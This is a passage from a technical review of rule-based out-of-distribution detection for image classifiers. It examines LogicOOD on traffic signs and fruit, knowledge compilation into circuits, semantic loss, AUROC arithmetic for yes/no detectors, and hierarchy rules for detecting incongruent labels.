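It also assumes that the rest of the system stays the same. Suppose a system flags images that break a rule and images on which the detectors have low confidence, and its operators tolerate false alarms on up to 5% of ordinary images. At first, the rules flag 1% of ordinary images and the confidence threshold flags another 4%. A new rule then raises the rules' share to 3%. To stay within 5%, the operators have to lower the confidence threshold until it flags only 2%, and outliers that the old threshold caught may now pass. The valid set has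 shrunk, as Proposition 4 requires, but the system could miss more outliers than before.

The proposition also gives no guarantee about replacing a detector. A more accurate colour network changes the predicted states, so an outlier that used to produce an invalid state may now produce a valid one. The proposition doesn't apply to weighted rules either, because a weight can be negative, and breaking a rule with a negative weight lowers the outlier score.

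### Checking one state and listing all of them

Each rule begins "for all $x$", but a program that checks one image at a time can drop this quantifier and insert the reported values. Every comparison, such as colour = red, is then true or false, and the checking time is proportional to the total length of the rules. For traffic signs, a program can do less work by looking up the official colour and shape of the reported class and comparing them with the reported ones.

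Inference in full first-order logic is undecidable, as Kirchheim and colleagues point out, so no program can answer every question that the language can express. They recommend restricted forms such as Horn clauses, which allow a program to check a state in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A Horn clause has the form "if A and B, then C", with any number of conditions but at most one conclusion. The stop-sign rule is equivalent to two Horn clauses, one that concludes "red" and one that concludes "octagon". The rule "if it is a red circle, it is a 30 km/h limit or a 50 km/h limit" is not a Horn clause, because its conclusion contains an "or".

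This restriction matters most when a program has to work out missing values from the rules. The detectors fill in every value of the state, so even the rule with "or" in its conclusion is easy to evaluate.

An alternative is to compute in advance whether each state is valid and store the results in a look-up table. At one bit per state, the table for the traffic-sign states takes up 215 bytes. Each additional yes/no attribute doubles the table's size. Fourteen attributes have $2^{14}$ = 16,384 combinations and need 2 kilobytes, while all 40 attributes in the CelebA face dataset have about 1.1 trillion combinations and would need 137 gigabytes.

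Storing only the valid states would save space, but it requires finding them first. Kirchheim and colleagues state in Proposition 2 that enumerating $\mathcal{S}$ is #P-hard. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") consists of problems of counting the solutions to a set of conditions, where any proposed solution is easy to check. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in this class. Enumerating $\mathcal{S}$ is #P-hard because any formula built from yes/no statements can serve as a knowledge base, and a fast way to list its valid states would also be a fast way to count them. Counting the solutions of such formulas is a standard #P-hard problem. All known methods take exponential time in the worst case.

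Many useful knowledge bases are far from the worst case. *Complexity of Probabilistic Reasoning for Neurosymbolic Classification Techniques* (Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia, 2024) examines which kinds of rules allow fast computation. One such kind is a hierarchy of categories in which unrelated categories exclude each other. A valid state contains either one category and all the broader categories above it, or no category at all, so a hierarchy with $k$ categories has $k + 1$ valid states. ImageNet's 1,000 classes and their broader categories come to as many as 1,860, so a program would have to list at most 1,861 valid states out of $2^{1860}$ possible ones.

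### Compiling rules into circuits

A set of valid states can be too long to list and still have a short description. Suppose that a state is valid if exactly 20 of 40 attributes apply. About 138 billion states satisfy this rule. Ledaguenel and colleagues describe them with small units, each of which represents a statement of the form "exactly $l$ of the first $k$ attributes apply". This statement is true in two cases:

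- attribute $k$ applies, and so do exactly $l - 1$ of the attributes before it
- attribute $k$ does not apply, and exactly $l$ of the attributes before it do

Each unit refers to two simpler ones, and many units refer to the same simpler unit, so 860 units are enough for all 138 billion states.

Such a structure is called a circuit, and translating rules into one is known as knowledge compilation. A circuit has input units for the values of the concepts, product units that act as "and", and sum units that act as "or". For traffic signs, it could compute

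$$C(z) = \sum_{k=1}^{43} [class = k]\,[colour = c_k]\,[shape = s_k]$$

where $c_k$ and $s_k$ are the official colour and shape of class $k$, and each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. For a valid state, exactly one of the 43 products equals 1, so the circuit returns 1. For an invalid state, all the products are 0.

Three properties make a circuit like this useful. It is decomposable because the factors in each product involve different concepts. It is smooth because all terms in the sum involve the same concepts. It is deterministic because no complete state makes more than one term non-zero.

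A program can use a circuit with these properties to answer questions that would otherwise require a list of all valid states. If the program replaces the ones and zeros with probabilities, a single pass through the circuit gives the total probability of the valid states, in time proportional to the circuit's size. If it also replaces each sum with a maximum, it finds the most probable valid state. The program can also leave out a concept, such as shape when the shape detector breaks down, by setting every shape bracket to 1. The circuit then returns 1 whenever the reported colour fits the reported class.

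In *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond by Compiling Description Logic Ontologies to Probabilistic Circuits*, Lazzari, Presutti and Vergari (2026) applied this technique to ontologies. An ontology is a formal description of the categories in a domain and the relations between them. In their introductory example, nothing can be both an artist and a record label. Only artists can influence artists, and only artists can be signed to labels. The statement that the label Dischord Records influenced the band The Smiths implies that Dischord Records is an artist, which contradicts its known category. The rules about influence and signing concern pairs of objects, whereas the traffic-sign rules describe one object at a time.

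To compile an ontology, Lazzari and colleagues first rewrite it so that negation applies only to individual categories. They then turn it into a formula of yes/no variables that describes two objects and the relations between them. A compiler converts the formula into a circuit, and another procedure removes all impossible combinations. The circuit for the music example has 14 variables.

Lazzari and colleagues compared the circuit with two established reasoning programs, HermiT and Pellet, on a randomly generated ontology with 10 categories and 5 relations. Each had to check whether a collection of facts was consistent with the ontology. For collections of fewer than 10,000 individuals, all of them took less than a second. For larger collections, the circuit on a graphics processor was almost a thousand times as fast as the other two. Lazzari and colleagues warn against treating this as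 a direct comparison, since HermiT and Pellet can handle more expressive languages. Much of the advantage also comes from the graphics processor, which can evaluate many sets of facts at once because a circuit consists only of sums and products.

Compilation does the hard work in advance, but the circuit can grow exponentially with the rules, as *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints* (2023) notes. Lazzari and colleagues gave their compiler ten minutes per ontology, and it failed to finish some of them, although none had more than 25 categories and 25 relations. They suggest that a different compiler might do better. Slow compilation would be acceptable for an OOD detector, because it happens once, before the system goes into use. No compiler is needed for 43 rules about colour and shape, because the circuit is just the sum above.

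### The probability mass on valid states

The strict check ignores how close each detector's decision was. A softer alternative uses all the probabilities and asks how much of the total falls on valid states:

$$P(\mathcal{S} \mid x) = \sum_{z \in \mathcal{S}} \prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i(z_i \mid x)$$

Here $p_i(z_i \mid x)$ is the probability that detector $i$ assigns to the value $z_i$. The product gives the probability of one complete state, and the sum adds the probabilities of all valid states. *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction* (2024) describes this calculation as weighted model counting, which counts the states that satisfy the rules, weighting each by its probability.

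Suppose that there are only three signs: stop (red octagon), priority road (yellow square) and keep right (blue circle). The detectors return these probabilities for two images:

| Value | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| stop sign / priority road / keep right | 0.60 / 0.30 / 0.10 | 0.98 / 0.01 / 0.01 |
| red / yellow / blue | 0.55 / 0.35 / 0.10 | 0.48 / 0.02 / 0.50 |
| octagon / square / circle | 0.50 / 0.40 / 0.10 | 0.97 / 0.01 / 0.02 |

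For image A, the three valid states have probabilities of 0.60 × 0.55 × 0.50 = 0.165, 0.30 × 0.35 × 0.40 = 0.042 and 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.001. The mass on valid states is their sum, 0.208. For image B, the red, octagonal stop sign has a probability of 0.98 × 0.48 × 0.97 ≈ 0.456, which is nearly all of the mass on valid states.

The strict check accepts image A, whose predicted state is a red, octagonal stop sign, and rejects image B because "blue" is slightly more probable than "red". But image A is more suspicious when judged by probability mass, because 79% of its probability falls on combinations that cannot exist. Image B looks like a stop sign in odd lighting.

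When the detectors are very confident, the two methods agree. If three detectors each give their preferred value a probability of 0.99, the predicted state has a probability of about 0.97. The mass on valid states is then at least 0.97 if that state is valid and at most 0.03 if it is not. Neural networks are often this confident even when they are wrong, so using probabilities may change fewer decisions than the example suggests. It also does not help detect an outlier that all the networks confidently describe as a yellow, square priority-road sign, because that state is valid and the mass on valid states is therefore close to 1.

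The probability mass on valid states is also low both when the detectors' outputs conflict and when they are uncertain. If every value of every concept is equally probable, the 43 valid traffic-sign states out of 1,720 receive a total of 2.5%. However, the mass is unaffected by uncertainty between signs that share a colour and a shape. If the class network gives the 30 km/h and 50 km/h limits a probability of 0.5 each, and the other networks are certain of a red circle, the mass is 1. MSP for the same class prediction is 0.5, which indicates high uncertainty. Using the mass would therefore avoid a false alarm on a blurred speed limit sign, but it would also mean accepting an unfamiliar red, circular sign that MSP might have caught.

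In *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) introduced the negative logarithm of this mass as a loss term for training networks. Adding it to the usual loss penalises a network for giving probability to states that break the rules. They derived it from a set of requirements and proved that it is the only function that meets them all, up to a constant factor. One requirement, which corresponds to Proposition 4, is that making a constraint stricter must never reduce the loss. The loss meets this requirement because a new rule can only remove non-negative terms from the sum, so the mass cannot increase.

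The formula multiplies the outputs because its derivation treats them as independent. This assumption is convenient with separate detectors, since no network estimates the joint probability of two values. It may fail in practice, because the same shadow can make both the colour and the shape of a sign hard to read.

The same mass appears in methods that force a network's answer to obey the rules. Ledaguenel and colleagues describe one such method, semantic conditioning, which divides the probability of each valid state by $P(\mathcal{S} \mid x)$ so that the probabilities of the valid states add up to 1. For image A, this raises the probability of a red, octagonal stop sign from 0.165 to 0.165/0.208, or about 79%. That may be a sensible answer if the image must show one of the three signs. For OOD detection, the division removes the warning, because the result looks fairly confident even though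 most of the original probability fell on impossible combinations.

Kirchheim and colleagues criticised the strict check for ignoring the detectors' uncertainty and proposed probabilistic reasoning as the next step. Kirchheim and Ortmeier later used Markov logic networks, but the weights in these networks represent how far each rule can be trusted, not how certain each detector is. The rules still apply to each detector's most probable value, so image B would count as a blue stop sign there too. There seems to be no published test of the probability mass on valid states as an outlier score. Such a test would need little computation, since the traffic-sign sum has only 43 terms and uses probabilities that the detectors already produce. It would need to include the ensemble, which averages the detectors' confidence without any rules, to show whether an improvement came from the rules or just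 from averaging out uncertain predictions.

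## The strict check and the outlier score built on it

Kirchheim and colleagues turned the valid set $\mathcal{S}$ into two outlier scores. The strict check depends only on whether the predicted state $\hat{z}$ is valid:

$$D_{strict}(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \hat{z} \in \mathcal{S} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This score treats all images with a valid state alike, so an outlier that the networks happen to describe as a yellow, square priority-road sign gets the same 0 as a real one. LogicOOD uses the networks' confidence to rank such images:

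$$D_{LogicOOD}(x) = \begin{cases} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i(x) & \text{if } \hat{z} \in \mathcal{S} \\ \tau & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $D_i$ is the MSP score of detector $i$, and $\tau$ is the decision threshold. The paper's general formula gives each detector its own weight $\lambda_i$, and equal weights produce the average shown here. Because the system flags every score of $\tau$ or more, it flags an invalid state whatever the threshold is.

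Suppose that the threshold is −0.8 and the class, colour and shape networks return these confidences for three images:

| Image | Confidences | Predicted state | Average MSP score | LogicOOD's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99, 0.97, 0.98 | valid | −0.98 | accept |
| B | 0.90, 0.50, 0.55 | valid | −0.65 | flag |
| C | 1.00, 0.99, 0.98 | invalid | −0.99 | flag |

The ensemble, which Kirchheim and colleagues used as a baseline, uses only the average. It flags B but accepts C, the image on which the networks are most confident. The strict check does the opposite.

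If the knowledge base is empty, every state is valid and LogicOOD is the same as the ensemble. If one detector also has a weight of 1 and the others 0, LogicOOD reduces to that detector's score. Kirchheim and colleagues therefore call the method a generalisation of existing detectors (Proposition 1). This means the formula can reproduce those detectors, but it doesn't show whether a real set of rules improves on them.

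### The argument from impossible regions

Kirchheim and colleagues justify the check with a short argument about sets. Let $\mathcal{X}_O$ be the set of all OOD inputs, $\mathcal{X}_R$ the inputs that an existing detector rejects, and $\mathcal{X}_P$ the inputs that prior knowledge rules out, such as blue stop signs. Inputs in $\mathcal{X}_P$ have zero probability under the training distribution, so all of them are OOD. A detector that also rejects $\mathcal{X}_P$ catches at least as many outliers as before:

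$$|\mathcal{X}_O \cap (\mathcal{X}_R \cup \mathcal{X}_P)| \geq |\mathcal{X}_O \cap \mathcal{X}_R|$$

It also raises no new false alarms, because every additional input it rejects is an outlier. Kirchheim and colleagues conclude that rejecting these inputs "can only improve the OOD detection performance".

The argument is valid, but no program can compute $\mathcal{X}_P$. The rules describe true states, and a program has only predicted ones. What the strict check actually rejects is

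$$\hat{\mathcal{X}}_P = \{x : \hat{z}(x) \notin \mathcal{S}\}$$

The inequality still holds for this set, since rejecting more inputs can't cause more outliers to be accepted, but the claim about false alarms no longer holds. If the colour network misreads an ordinary stop sign as blue, the image belongs to $\hat{\mathcal{X}}_P$ even though it isn't improbable.

The same thing can happen in the paper's introductory example, where blue points lie only in the top right quadrant and orange points only in the bottom left. A program can read a point's quadrant from its coordinates without error, but a classifier predicts its colour by separating the two groups with a straight line. If an orange point in the bottom left quadrant falls on the wrong side of that line, the classifier labels it blue. The check then rejects this ordinary point because blue points cannot be in that quadrant.

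Errors can also hide an impossible input, as when a colour network that relies on lettering reports "red" for a blue stop sign.

The argument also covers different inputs from the ones the experiments test. It concerns inputs such as blue stop signs, whose true state breaks a rule, but the test images are unrelated to traffic signs. A sofa, for example, has no complete true state, and the check catches it only if the three networks happen to give descriptions that clash. The argument does not imply that they will, so only measurements can show how often they do.

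### What the strict check's numbers mean

Kirchheim and colleagues tested the scores on traffic signs and on fruit. "Logic+" and "LogicOOD+" in the table are the strict check and LogicOOD with an additional detector trained on auxiliary outliers. All values are percentages:

| Detector | Signs: AUROC | Signs: FPR95 | Fruit: AUROC | Fruit: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 99.04 | 2.54 | 96.40 | 18.35 |
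| Mahalanobis | 99.70 | 1.11 | 99.86 | 0.36 |
| ViM | 96.96 | 6.08 | 99.94 | 0.06 |
| Ensemble | 99.77 | 0.99 | 98.19 | 8.58 |
| Strict check | 86.08 | 100.00 | 74.55 | 100.00 |
| LogicOOD | 99.85 | 0.60 | 98.51 | 7.33 |
| Logic+ | 99.92 | 0.13 | 99.88 | 0.17 |
| LogicOOD+ | 99.94 | 0.13 | 99.91 | 0.17 |

The strict check's FPR95 is 100% here because the measure is designed for graded scores and the check gives only a yes/no answer. The figure does not mean that the check flags every ordinary sign.

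Let $t$ be the share of OOD images that a yes/no detector flags and $f$ the share of ID images that it flags. In a random pair of one OOD and one ID image, the OOD image scores higher if the detector flags it and not the ID image, which has probability $t(1-f)$. The two images tie if the detector flags both or neither, and a tie counts half. So

$$\text{AUROC} = t(1-f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[tf + (1-t)(1-f)\right] = \frac{1 + t - f}{2}$$

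The formula also follows from the ROC curve, which plots $t$ against $f$ for every threshold. A yes/no detector gives only one point between the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1). *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) describes the usual practice of joining such points with straight lines. The area under the two resulting segments is $(1 + t - f)/2$.

For traffic signs, an AUROC of 86.08% means that $t - f$ is 72.16 percentage points. LogicOOD flags every image that the strict check flags, and at the threshold that catches 95% of outliers, it flags 0.60% of ordinary signs. The strict check therefore flags at most 0.60% of ordinary signs ($f$) and catches between 72.2% and 72.8% of outliers ($t$).

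That explains the FPR95, because catching 95% of the outliers requires lowering the threshold from 1 to 0, where the detector flags every image, including ordinary signs. The same would happen to a yes/no detector that had no false alarms but caught only 94% of outliers. In the 2025 rerun by Kirchheim and Ortmeier, the strict check had an average FPR95 of 93.76%, so it must have caught at least 95% of the outliers in some of the tests.

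The AUROC of 86.08% is also a poor basis for comparing the strict check with MSP, which scored 99.04%. AUROC measures MSP's ranking across all thresholds, whereas the strict check has a single setting with very few false alarms. It would be fairer to compare how many outliers each catches when MSP also flags at most 0.6% of ordinary signs, but AUROC and FPR95 don't show that.

### The networks do not guess at random

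If OOD images produced all 1,720 traffic-sign states equally often, 97.5% of them would break a rule. The measured share is about 72%, so OOD images get a valid state roughly eleven times as often as they would under random guessing (27.5% instead of 2.5%). The networks' outputs on these images must therefore follow some pattern that often satisfies the rules.

One possible reason is that the networks give some answers, such as red circles, more often than others, so their outputs match by coincidence. But if one appearance dominates and the networks' outputs are independent, coincidence explains the whole 27% only if the class label and the colour-shape pair each indicate that appearance for about half of all outliers (0.52 × 0.52 ≈ 27%). The networks may instead respond to the same features of each image. For a photo of a round, bluish object, all three outputs may describe a blue, circular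 sign.

To separate these explanations, one could pair the class label from one outlier with the colour and shape from another, and count how many of the shuffled states are valid. Shuffling preserves how often each answer occurs but removes any dependence on the particular image. If about 27% of the shuffled states are still valid, the frequency of the answers is enough to explain the original share.

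There is independent evidence that networks tend to default to particular answers on unfamiliar inputs. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) studied how predictions change as inputs move away from the training distribution. On eight datasets, the predictions tended to approach a constant close to the best prediction a network could make without using the input. For a classifier, that prediction is the share of each class in the training data. The paper traced this to the later layers, where the signal from unusual inputs is weaker, so fixed terms in the network (the biases) largely determine the output.

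If the three sign networks fall back on such defaults, each returns the most common value in its own training labels. When the most common class is a red, circular speed limit and most signs are red and circular, the default state is valid and the rules miss the outlier. But suppose 40% of the training images show priority-road signs, 30% show the 30 km/h limit and 30% show the 50 km/h limit. The default class is then "priority road" while the default colour is red, so the state is invalid and the rules catch every outlier that produces the defaults. Engineers could work out the default state from the label counts before training the networks.

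*Exactness at Inference* (2026) regards fallback predictions in general as in some respects more dangerous than diverging outputs, because a plausible constant arouses less suspicion. A valid default state is an example, since the networks agree with each other although none of them has extracted much information from the image.

I would not rely much on the fallback explanation for traffic signs, though. Kang and colleagues tested altered versions of known classes, such as rotated digits and noisy photographs, rather than unrelated images, and they found exceptions, including adversarial inputs (images altered to mislead a network). A complete fallback would also produce low confidence whenever the training classes are reasonably balanced. The sign classifier called some outliers "priority road" with 100% confidence, so those outliers clearly did not cause a complete fallback.

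### Traffic signs

The ID test set contains 12,630 photographs of German signs. For the outliers, Kirchheim and colleagues used five collections from three sources: close-up textures, LSUN scenes in a cropped and a resized version, and TinyImageNet photographs in the same two versions. All of the networks were pre-trained on ImageNet photographs, so the TinyImageNet outliers, which are small ImageNet pictures, were not new to them. This applies equally to the competing detectors, but other kinds of outlier might be harder for all of them.

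Over ten training runs with different random seeds, LogicOOD had an average AUROC of 99.85% ± 0.01 (standard error), compared with 99.77% ± 0.03 for the ensemble. Its FPR95 was 0.60%, or about 76 false alarms among the test signs, compared with 0.99%, or about 125, for the ensemble. Kirchheim and colleagues report that LogicOOD significantly outperformed the ensemble and the other kinds of detector in a t-test (p < 0.05). The test supports the claim that the ranking would hold if the models were retrained, but it cannot show that the ranking would hold for a different choice of outliers.

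They also tried calibrating the networks' confidence with a temperature fitted on validation images. This changed neither the AUROC nor the FPR95 of LogicOOD, and it can't affect the strict check, because dividing all logits by the same positive number doesn't change which value is most probable.

Most of the improvement over MSP comes from using three networks. Replacing the class network's MSP score with the ensemble raises AUROC by 0.73 points, and adding the rules raises it by another 0.08. The ensemble lowers FPR95 by 1.55 points, and the rules lower it by another 0.39. The ensemble left few false alarms, however, and the rules removed almost 40% of them.

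The rules catch 72% of the outliers on their own but add little because the ensemble must already rank most of those outliers correctly. Images that lead to contradictory descriptions usually also lower at least one network's confidence. The rules still help by leaving fewer outliers for the confidence scores to catch. LogicOOD reaches 95% once low confidence identifies about 82% of the outliers the rules miss, so the threshold can be more lenient towards ordinary signs.

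This works only if the rules rarely reject an ordinary sign. LogicOOD gives all invalid states the same score, so an ordinary sign with an invalid state ties with the 72% of outliers that the rules catch and ranks above the other 28%. Counting ties as half, outliers beat it only 36% of the time. If the rules reject a share $f$ of ordinary signs, then even a perfect ranking of all other images leaves

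$$\text{AUROC} \leq 1 - 0.64f$$

The ensemble reached an AUROC of 99.77% without rules, so the rules could improve on it only if they rejected fewer than about 0.36% of ordinary signs. LogicOOD reached 99.85%, which implies that the rules rejected at most 0.23%, or about 30 of the 12,630 ordinary signs. On primates, where the detectors made more mistakes, adding the rules lowered the ensemble's AUROC from 95.89% to 92.19%.

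It is less clear why three networks do better than one. Kirchheim and colleagues think predicting several targets helps. But averaging several networks often improves OOD detection even when they all predict the same target, as in the usual ensemble, which trains copies of one classifier from different starting points. The results do not include three copies of the class network, which would show whether colour and shape matter or whether any three networks would do. That comparison would also be fairer than the one with MSP, which needs less computation because it uses only one network.

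The outliers in this test are also easy in one respect, because none of the collections consists of objects made to look like signs. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) tested a sign-recognition system on vehicle hardware. On the road, the system labelled a large decorative blue board with text as a direction sign, with 89% confidence. The board had the colour and shape of a direction sign, so accurate colour and shape networks would have confirmed the mistake.

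### Fruit

For the fruit experiment, Kirchheim and colleagues used photographs of 33 types of fruit and only two networks, one for the type and one for the colour. The rules assign a colour to each type. The set-up was otherwise similar to that of the traffic-sign experiment.

The strict check is much weaker with one attribute. Its AUROC of 74.55% means that the share of outliers it flagged was 49 points higher than the share of ordinary fruit it flagged. By the same reasoning as for traffic signs, it caught between 49% and 56% of the outliers. If the colour network picked one of $k$ colours at random and each fruit had one permitted colour, a share $1 - 1/k$ of outliers would break a rule. Even with three colours, that share would be 67%, so here too the networks agree more often than they would by chance.

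LogicOOD reached an AUROC of 98.51% and an FPR95 of 7.33%, compared with 98.19% and 8.58% for the ensemble. However, the standard errors for FPR95 are 1.34 points for LogicOOD and 1.45 for the ensemble, both larger than the 1.25-point difference between them. If the runs are treated as independent, the data do not show that the rules helped. A run-by-run comparison could be more sensitive, because the same two networks can supply both scores. Adding a second network had a larger effect, cutting MSP's FPR95 by more than half.

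Neither step brought LogicOOD close to the best detectors. ViM scored 99.94% and Mahalanobis 99.86%, both with an FPR95 below 0.4%, and neither needs a colour network or any rules. These methods use the networks' features, whereas LogicOOD relies on MSP for images with a valid state. Kirchheim and colleagues suggest replacing MSP with a feature-based detector. The formula permits this without any change to the rules, but a better detector would leave fewer errors for the rules to correct. With ViM at 99.94%, even a few rejected bananas could cancel the benefit.

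### LogicOOD+ and the sign detector

LogicOOD+ adds the yes/no sign detector and its rule to LogicOOD. Kirchheim and colleagues trained this detector, the fourth network, on signs and on auxiliary outliers from a cleaned subset of 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small photographs from the web. The subset did not overlap with the test outliers.

LogicOOD+ reduced FPR95 from 0.60% to 0.13%, or from about 76 false alarms to 16. The improvement came from the fourth network, the sign detector. Logic+ in the table has this network but no confidence ranking, and its FPR95 is also 0.13%. Its AUROC is 99.92%, compared with 99.94% for LogicOOD+. The networks' average confidence therefore adds almost nothing once the sign detector is in place.

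By the formula for yes/no detectors, an AUROC of 99.92% means that the share of outliers flagged is 99.84 points higher than the share of ordinary signs flagged. Logic+ flags 0.13% of ordinary signs, so it catches about 99.97% of the outliers. The colour and shape rules missed more than 27% of the outliers, so the sign detector caught about 99.9% of the ones they missed.

The colour and shape rules may be almost superfluous in LogicOOD+. If the sign detector does equally well on outliers with contradictory descriptions, it catches about 99.9% of all outliers by itself, and the rules add less than a tenth of a percentage point. This is an inference, because the results table has no row for the sign detector alone. The added rule only requires the detector's answer to be "yes", which makes it equivalent to an ordinary classifier trained to separate signs from other images. The gain from LogicOOD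 to LogicOOD+ is therefore much stronger evidence for training on outliers than for logical reasoning.

The fruit results show the same pattern. The extra detector raised the strict check's AUROC from 74.55% to 99.88%, and confidence ranking added 0.03 points. LogicOOD+ then did about as well as ViM, with no statistically significant difference, although ViM did not use outliers.

How far this carries over depends on the outliers that a system meets in use. Both the auxiliary and the test outliers for traffic signs are mostly small photographs of everyday subjects, so the sign detector had good examples to learn from. It may do less well on unfamiliar kinds of outlier, as Li and colleagues' "anything else" class did when it recognised bottles but not hamsters. Kirchheim and colleagues show one outlier that their own method missed. The class network labelled it "keep left" with 96.37% confidence,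 the other networks reported a blue circle, and the sign detector accepted it as a sign. They note that it closely resembled a roundabout sign.

Even so, the fourth network has a practical advantage over retraining the classifier with outliers. Engineers can add or replace it without changing the class network, so accuracy on ordinary signs stays the same. When it rejects an image, they also know that the reason was "not a sign" rather than a clash between colour and class.

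### Replications and related work

No independent replication of these experiments seems to have appeared by October 2026. The closest is a rerun on traffic signs by Kirchheim and Ortmeier, two of the three original authors, who used the same dataset and a similar design. The rules reduced the ensemble's FPR95 from 0.86% to 0.48%, which confirms that the small gain was not due to chance in the first runs.

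Other groups have studied images that break rules, but they used different data and baselines, so their results neither confirm nor refute the traffic-sign figures. *NeSyLAD* (Dahmardeh, Saadatpour and Setti, 2025) combines a network that finds the components in an industrial image with symbolic rules to detect wrong quantities or arrangements.

Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026), in *When Rule Violations Are Rare*, address the premise that fails in the argument from impossible regions. They object that purely symbolic systems depend on "brittle perception outputs", so they train small networks to estimate from the detectors' features whether a rule holds, instead of applying the rule to each detector's final answer. Ordinary training images contain no violations to learn from, so their method, called chimera training, combines features from different images. For the stop-sign rule, it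 could pair the class features of a stop sign with the colour features of a blue sign. Because both labels are known, the program can label the combination as a violation, and nobody has to find or generate a picture of a blue stop sign.

Across three image and video datasets, this method detected rule violations better than multiplying the detectors' probabilities as if they were independent, especially for rules about relations and rules with several parts. It also worked on a video dataset where the individual detectors were poor. Most of the improvement came from the combined training examples, since one large network trained on them did nearly as well as the separate small ones. However, Ascárate and colleagues define an anomaly as an input that breaks a given rule, not one that is improbable under the training distribution. A blue stop sign is an anomaly in both senses. The stop-sign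 rule does not apply to a sofa, so their results do not show whether the method would detect one among traffic signs.

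## Class hierarchies: contradictions between general and specific labels

Colour and shape rules compare a class with its appearance, while hierarchy rules compare a specific label with the broader labels it implies. Every gibbon is a lesser ape and every lesser ape is an ape, so if one network labels an image "gibbon" and another classifies it as not an ape, at least one of them is wrong. Hierarchy rules can detect this contradiction without any information about what apes look like.

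### Incongruent events

*Beyond Novelty Detection* (Weinshall, Hermansky and colleagues, 2008) focuses on incongruent events, which are inputs that a general classifier accepts but the specific classifiers reject. It gives less attention to inputs that every known model rejects, since these are often just noise. A dog of an unknown breed is an incongruent event if the general classifier confidently labels it a dog, while the classifiers for Afghans, Beagles and Collies, the only breeds the system covers, reject it just as confidently.

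Their definition compares two estimates of the same probability. $Q_{dog}(X)$ comes from a classifier trained directly on dogs and other things, without breed labels. $Q^s_{dog}(X)$ comes from the classifiers for the more specific concepts:

$$Q^s_{dog} = Q_{Afghan} + Q_{Beagle} + Q_{Collie}$$

The input is incongruent if $Q_{dog}$ is much greater than $Q^s_{dog}$. For example, if the dog classifier returns 0.95 and the three breed classifiers return 0.04, 0.03 and 0.03, then $Q_{dog}$ is 0.95 and $Q^s_{dog}$ is 0.10. The definition sets no minimum gap, so each application needs its own threshold.

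In a part hierarchy, "dog" is the specific concept and its parts are the general ones, since many other animals also have a head, legs and a tail. A dog must have all of these parts, whereas in a class hierarchy it only has to belong to one of the breeds. The general estimate is therefore the product $Q^g_{dog} = Q_{head} \cdot Q_{legs} \cdot Q_{tail}$, and the input is incongruent if this product is much greater than $Q_{dog}$. That can happen with a donkey that has a cat's tail, where each part is familiar but the whole animal is not a dog.

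Weinshall and colleagues list four possible outcomes when a specific and a general classifier examine the same input:

| Specific classifier | General classifier | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| rejects | rejects | noise or a completely new concept |
| rejects | accepts | incongruent event |
| accepts | rejects | the models are wrong |
| accepts | accepts | known concept |

They tested the part hierarchy on speech, where words are made of sounds. They limited a speech recogniser to the 4,968 most frequent words in its training texts, so any other word in the 2.5 hours of test recordings counted as unknown. A second system identified individual sounds from short stretches of the recording, without a vocabulary. When a speaker used an unknown word, the recogniser still had to pick a known one, but the sounds of that word often differed from those the second system identified. A neural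 network that compared the two outputs to detect unknown words had an equal error rate of about 11%, which is both its miss rate and its false-alarm rate at the threshold where the two are equal.

The recogniser has no "none of these" output, but the comparison still works because the word it selects implies sounds that can conflict with another system's output. The traffic-sign rules likewise derive a colour and a shape from the class label.

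The class hierarchy was harder to use. Weinshall and colleagues first built a separate model of each subclass and looked for inputs that all of these models rejected, with mediocre results. They then trained classifiers to distinguish pairs of subclasses, and flagged an input if the winning subclass won its comparisons only narrowly. In a test with 17 speakers, six of whom belonged to a trusted group, this method recognised strangers from their faces and voices better than a standard novelty detector did. However, a narrow win indicates low confidence rather than a contradiction between labels. *Beyond novelty detection* (Weinshall, Zweig and colleagues, 2012), a longer version of the work, added further kinds of data, including unfamiliar movements in video.

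### Subclass, exclusion and exhaustiveness rules

A knowledge base can describe a hierarchy with three types of rule. A subclass rule says that everything in a narrow category also belongs to a broader one. An exclusion rule says that nothing belongs to two categories at once. An exhaustiveness rule says that the known subclasses are the only ones. For a small system that knows gibbons, gorillas and macaques, examples of the three are:

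$$gibbon(x) \rightarrow ape(x)$$
$$ape(x) \rightarrow \neg monkey(x)$$
$$ape(x) \rightarrow gibbon(x) \vee gorilla(x)$$

The sign ∨ means "or". The exhaustiveness rule is correct for this knowledge base, which describes ID images, because the training images contain no apes other than those the rule lists. The rule is false for apes in general, because orangutans and chimpanzees are apes too.

The output "gibbon but not ape" breaks the subclass rule, and Weinshall and colleagues would take this as a sign that the models are wrong. The output "ape but neither gibbon nor gorilla" is what they call an incongruent event. It satisfies the subclass and exclusion rules and breaks only the exhaustiveness rule.

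Whether the networks can produce that report depends on how they choose the species. Suppose that the small system has yes/no networks for "ape" and "monkey". For the species, it could have one network that must pick gibbon, gorilla or macaque, or three yes/no networks that can all answer "no". The table shows how many states stay valid as we add rules:

| Rules | One species network (12 states) | Three yes/no species networks (32 states) |
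|---|---|---|
| Subclass rules | 6 | 15 |
| Exclusion rules added | 3 | 6 |
| Exhaustiveness rules added | 3 | 4 |
| "Every image shows an ape or a monkey" added | 3 | 3 |

With yes/no species networks, the exhaustiveness rules remove two states, "ape, but no known ape" and "monkey, but no known monkey". With a single species network, they remove no further states, because that network always outputs a species. If the output is an ape species, the exhaustiveness rule for apes is satisfied. If the output is macaque while the ape network outputs "yes", the state is already invalid, because macaques are monkeys and monkeys are not apes. A single species network therefore cannot indicate an ape of no known species, which is the case the exhaustiveness rule for apes would detect.

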